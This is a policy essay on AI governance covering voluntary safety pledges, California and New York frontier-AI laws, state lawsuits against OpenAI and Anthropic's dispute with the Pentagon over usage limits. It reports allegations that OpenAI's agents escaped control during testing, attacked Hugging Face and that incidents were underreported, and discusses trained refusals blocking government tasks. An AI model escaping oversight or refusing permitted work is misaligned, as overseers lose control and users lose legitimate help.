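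A standards body without those features would look more like Responsible Care than FINRA. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea, so Meta might well stay out. Government backing doesn't guarantee good inspections either. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud.

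INPO now faces some of the difficulties that an AI standards body would face. Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. The NRC also plans to inspect power plants less often. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC's Ho Nieh justifies this by arguing that the industry's safety culture is extremely robust. That argument is reasonable for plants that INPO inspects, but a start-up that stayed out of INPO would get less government scrutiny and no scrutiny from its peers.

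## Whether voluntary agreements lead to law or delay it

The NRC plans to inspect less because the nuclear industry inspects itself, and promises by AI developers could likewise lead legislators to do less. If six companies have already agreed to hire auditors, a senator may see little need for a law requiring it. The more hopeful hypothesis is that pledges lead to laws, because companies find out how to do something, officials see that it works, and legislators then require it of everyone.

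Both hypotheses can be true of the same pledge, because it might make a modest law more likely and a strict one less likely. Two American states provide some evidence for this.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, as companies had promised to do at Seoul, if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It also penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

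Other clauses cover the information sharing that companies had promised the Biden administration. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review, the largest must also send the state's emergency office a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law firm MoFo (2025) also lists whistleblower protections, which neither the White House nor the Seoul text had included.

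California's SB 53 turned the promise to publish a framework into law, but it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In 2024 California's legislators passed a stricter bill than SB 53. That bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic, after winning some amendments, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 builds on their June 2025 report, which recommended more transparency and policy based on empirical research, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With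 First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did.

Much the same happened in New York. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

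Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It dropped the prohibition and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to MoFo's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the agreed law "narrower and less punitive" than the June bill. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

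New York is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as part of a marked departure from California's approach. However, the state's public records law won't apply to the incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Officials will learn more than they did under voluntary reporting, but the researchers who score companies from public documents may not.

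The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has only just assembled the people to enforce it. In September, the state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee and Governor Hochul suggested that the state could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire* (2026). The office opened registration for developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's own law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

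### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union passed its AI Act before the Commission published the voluntary code of practice. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the code was published. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine those developers from 2 August 2026.

A developer that refuses to sign the code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

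Meta's refusal to sign the code therefore gained it much less than its refusal to sign the Paris Call. Meta doesn't have to use the code's methods, but it still has to assess and reduce the risks of its most capable models if it offers them in Europe. Signing a code can't do much to delay a law that already exists, though companies could still lobby over what the code required.

The code also contains a version of the hardest Seoul promise. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. That clause is more demanding than anything in the Californian law, although each company writes its own criteria.

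| Voluntary clause | Legal clause | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Publish one and comply with it (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Tell governments about risks (White House, 2023) | Report critical incidents within 72 hours (RAISE Act) | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Test models and protect their weights (White House, 2023) | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and secure them (EU AI Act) | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
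| In the extreme, don't develop or deploy a model (Seoul) | None in either state; in the EU, a clause in the voluntary code | None | Not applicable |

### Federal promises that did not become law

For a while, the 2023 White House commitments seemed to be turning into federal law. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that made part of their promises compulsory. The companies had promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department the results of such tests and how they protected the model weights. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he didn't need Congress to pass a new law.

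President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but hadn't finished it. The binding version of the promises had lasted less than 15 months, and the voluntary version continued after it ended. A president can issue an executive order quickly because it takes only one person, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly for the same reason.

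In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

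OpenAI had explicitly tied voluntary agreements to this effort. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI bills. In a letter to Newsom that August, it suggested that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These proposals are probably the best documentary evidence for the delay hypothesis, because they show a developer asking governments to accept voluntary agreements in place of state rules.

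Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, three days after describing its own expanded monitoring, the company asked the state to toughen the law by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, with stronger cybersecurity throughout. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the new rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar point in its letter to Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

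The request fits the hypothesis that voluntary practice leads to law, though the motive is selfish. Once a company has paid for a safeguard, it gains more from a law that makes its rivals pay for one too. It will therefore support a law requiring what it already does, but it has much less reason to support further requirements.

The industry has funded both sides. Greg Brockman, who signed the 2026 accord for OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group that wants one light national standard. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

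### The Senate in September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

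The Senate can pass a bill without a formal vote if no senator objects, and two senators tried to use this procedure. One of them, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried and failed to speed up a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install an emergency shutdown mechanism, Mark (2026) reports in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*.

On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board and required developers to give it access to their models 45 days before release. This was a fairly direct attempt to codify an existing arrangement, since Trump's June executive order had invited developers to offer security agencies early access voluntarily. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected on the same day that six companies signed the White House accord.

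Warner's bill could still get an ordinary vote after the objection, and he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). But an ordinary vote takes Senate time that other business also needs, and elections were five weeks away.

### How a promise can acquire legal force anyway

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a promise even if legislators never turn it into law, because a false claim about safety can count as deceiving consumers.

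Facebook made voluntary privacy promises to its users, and a government order later made some of them binding. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of breaking those promises, and Facebook settled by accepting the order. The commission later accused it of violating the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

California is trying something similar with OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations.

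The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. Its spokesman, quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), says the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. But the state claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts", according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

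Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. His office had been monitoring AI companies' compliance with state law more broadly, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The older laws cover more kinds of conduct. A nuisance claim, for instance, concerns danger to the public and doesn't require a broken promise.

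The possible fines depend on how a judge counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the only violations were 53 incidents that OpenAI failed to disclose, its two corporate defendants would together owe at most $265,000. If each of 100,000 misled customers counted as a violation, they could owe up to $500 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

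A court order might matter more than the money. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, and a company that disobeys such an order risks contempt of court. The order could turn a vague public assurance about monitoring into a specific duty that a judge would interpret.

Florida has asked for an even stronger order. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, with ten claims that include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The case is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, but Uthmeier's 28 September request to the court bears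 directly on development.

Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). To get the injunction, Florida has to persuade a judge, among other things, that it is likely to win and that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. The request hadn't stopped OpenAI from launching new models seven weeks later, when it released GPT-6.2.

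Private plaintiffs can also sue, although neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives them a right to enforce its requirements. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack rely on California's computer-crime law and cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape liability on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously. In *Scientific American*'s *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, another plaintiff says he spent two years trying to get AI safety laws passed in Hawaii and turned to the courts after the bills failed. He accuses OpenAI of abandoning its key safety commitments.

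In a negligence case, by contrast, a plaintiff has to prove that the company's carelessness caused harm, but not that it lied. Voluntary standards can help establish what a careful company would do, but a court can require more. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, although radios weren't yet standard in the industry. If outside audits of monitoring became normal under the 2026 accord, a plaintiff could argue that Microsoft should have had one, even though it didn't sign.

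Investors can sue a company that misled them, but disclosing a risk makes it harder for shareholders to argue later that the company hid it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Courts also often treat broad statements of principle as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the company's chief executive broke its code of conduct, because the court read the code as a set of goals and not a guarantee that everyone would meet them.

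A developer that promises to "take safety seriously" runs little legal risk, while one that promises to log every action its agents take could be sued if it fails to. Lawyers will advise companies to make fewer specific promises, which are also the ones outsiders can check. Lawsuits may therefore make developers more careful about what they do but less willing to commit to it in public.

### What caused what

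The most striking evidence that voluntary agreements delay law is that the agreement was signed on 29 September, the same day Senate talks on AI safety were reported to have stalled, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. On the morning of the signing, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill in time. The signing can't have caused the stall because the stall came first, though senators may have known that an agreement was on the way.

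Cruz also blocked bills that had little to do with the accord. The next day he stopped fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Trump opposed a federal law both before and after the signing.

If a bill was likely to fail anyway, its failure is only weak evidence that a voluntary accord was responsible. Suppose Warner's bill had a 95% chance of failing if the accord had no effect, and a 99% chance if the accord made senators complacent. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that it made them complacent should raise that estimate only to 51% after the bill failed. A bill that had been close to passing would have been a much better test.

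The argument that pledges serve as drafts of later laws has a similar weakness. California's legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the companies made their promises in Seoul, so those promises can't have created the desire to regulate. They may have influenced the form of SB 53, which relies on safety frameworks like those the companies had by then agreed to write. But that similarity could also have a common cause, because some researchers had been recommending safety frameworks to both companies and governments.

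South Korea and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, received the same promises on the same day. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, including safety duties for very large models, and it took effect in January 2026. Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had still not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. The text of the pledge doesn't explain this difference, since it was the same for both countries.

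These cases are better evidence that pledges influence what a law contains than that they influence whether it passes. In both California and New York, legislators voted for a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but the laws eventually enacted mostly required leading developers to publish and follow the kind of framework they already had. This roughly fits the model in which companies volunteer improvements to head off stricter rules. However, a ban is also harder to pass than a disclosure rule when companies lobby against it, and the governors might have removed it even without the Seoul pledges.

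## What happens when a government rejects a company's limits

While California and New York asked developers for more restraint than some of them wanted, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to loosen its limits. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sell Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human.

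### How the dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always included both limits. At first, the limits didn't seem to bother anyone. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic was not opposed to military work, since its terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

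In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two, and the dispute then moved quickly:

- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training on the same day, so it was giving up one costly limit while defending another.
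- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon that day.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under two different laws. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
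- 27 August: Judge Rita Lin in California, who had temporarily blocked the measures in March, ruled that they were unconstitutional retaliation.
- 25 September: A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

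On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more commonly goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The law that Lin considered fits that use, because it defines the risk as the chance that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product or how it works, a definition that an American company with strong opinions fits much more easily.

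The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Hegseth's announcement complained of the company's "arrogance". Officials had also threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and afterwards they kept discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit held instead, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect such a refusal.

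The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology. Lin found that once Claude is installed on a military system, Anthropic can't see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude beforehand, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. In one such case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in a military operation abroad, though Lin records that Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

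So a supplier may be unable to alter the model a soldier is using today but still able to shape the next one. Every developer can do that, though, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. According to the government, Anthropic differed from other developers because officials no longer trusted it.

The appeals ruling could worry other developers. The court treated training a model to refuse some requests as part of the evidence that the model is a security risk, and all the leading developers train their models this way.

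### Who should decide

Voters can't remove a supplier's chief executive as they can a president. If Congress has allowed a use and the commander-in-chief wants it, it is hard to see why a software company should have the last word. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their tools will do. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic says it never wanted a role in operational decisions. But someone has to interpret a contract with exceptions, and a war is a bad time to argue about what the contract means.

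The appeals court gave weight to this when it refused in April to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the court compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the military buys AI during a conflict.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Amodei (2026) argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. This objection is close to an ordinary product warning, and the manufacturer is probably the right party to give it.

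The argument for the limit on surveillance is more political. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thinks the law hasn't caught up with this. He may well be right, but the company is substituting its own view of what the law should be for the law as it stands, which is what the government objects to.

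Companies often turn down lawful work for moral reasons, and Anthropic never argued that the Pentagon had to buy from it. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin's order left the Pentagon free not to buy Claude. The two sides disagree over what else the government may do to a company that says no.

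Anthropic's case is much stronger than the government's on the measures of 27 February, which applied to agencies with no military role and to private deals unrelated to defence. The government's case is stronger for the narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld, because a department that doesn't want Claude in its own systems has a reason to stop its contractors from building it into them.

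### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

| | Permitted use | Surveillance and weapons | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, which the Pentagon refused | Most military and intelligence work | Both uses prohibited | Anthropic trains the model but can't change it once installed |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | OpenAI runs them on its cloud service |
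| Google | Any lawful purpose | "Should not" be used for either without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower than those red lines. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department policy it cites, a 2023 directive, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and says a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the device itself.

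The surveillance clause became stronger within days. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", as customers boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using purchased data, the gap Amodei had identified. The amendment applies to "intentional" use and refers back to existing law, so a determined lawyer could find loopholes. Still, the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI something close to one of Anthropic's two limits, one day before Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk.

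This also weakens the government's security argument. OpenAI kept full discretion over its safeguards and can update them while the military is using the model, so it has more continuing control than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might alter its model, OpenAI's contract should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

It is hard to know what else the contracts contain. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. One document contains a request for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence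 Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google had once gone further than Anthropic. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

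Google removed that promise in February 2025. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The president of a union representing some Google workers told Wired that the change was deeply concerning and objected that the company had not consulted its employees, but Google did not restore the pledge.

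In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about a thousand. This time Google didn't back down. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, which it couldn't easily do in 2018.

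Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thinks Google's contract is weaker than OpenAI's because it doesn't guarantee even the limit on surveillance. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. But in February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. Perhaps it is easier to turn down one obviously lethal project than to restrict a model that a customer can use for almost anything.

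### Whether the contract simply moved

In May, the War Department announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use." By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The targeting and intelligence system that grew out of Project Maven had switched months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael, who is not a neutral judge, said they liked the new ChatGPT better than Claude.

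A customer needs only one willing supplier, so a limit on use gets harder to maintain as the number of suppliers grows, just as a joint slowdown does. The suppliers could refuse together, but that would raise the same antitrust problem.

Anthropic's refusal may have achieved a little more than this suggests. OpenAI might not have won its surveillance amendment without the public argument Anthropic started, although it is impossible to be sure. The government's move away from Claude also took time. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude to help identify targets in Iran in March, after Trump's ban. The government also still wanted Mythos for cybersecurity. A developer with a clearly better product has more room to insist on terms, but only until a rival catches up. Michael said that relying on one supplier had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so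 rivals would have gained some of this work anyway.

Nobody outside the government can tell whether the military uses the new suppliers' models for anything that Anthropic would have prohibited. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the limits would have prevented very little. Anthropic couldn't have checked either, because it couldn't see how the military used Claude. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

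### The price of refusing

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company told Lin that the full set of measures, if left in place, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about being associated with it. Lin's injunction prevented most of the damage, and the government cited reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing. But another supplier deciding whether to copy Anthropic would have to consider the losses Anthropic was threatened with as well as those it suffered. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

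This makes it hard to conclude much from the industry's apparent agreement. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google says it remains committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's spokesman have all said much the same. But they disagree about whether a supplier can enforce these limits, and the suppliers that gave up most of that power got the contracts. Some of them may have thought the Pentagon was right. Others may have been influenced by what happened to Anthropic, which itself signed the White House accord four days after losing its appeal.

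Congress could write both limits into law, which would answer the government's objection that unelected executives were making the rules. It had not done so when Google signed its deal in April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), so companies' limits depended on contracts that might contain loopholes.
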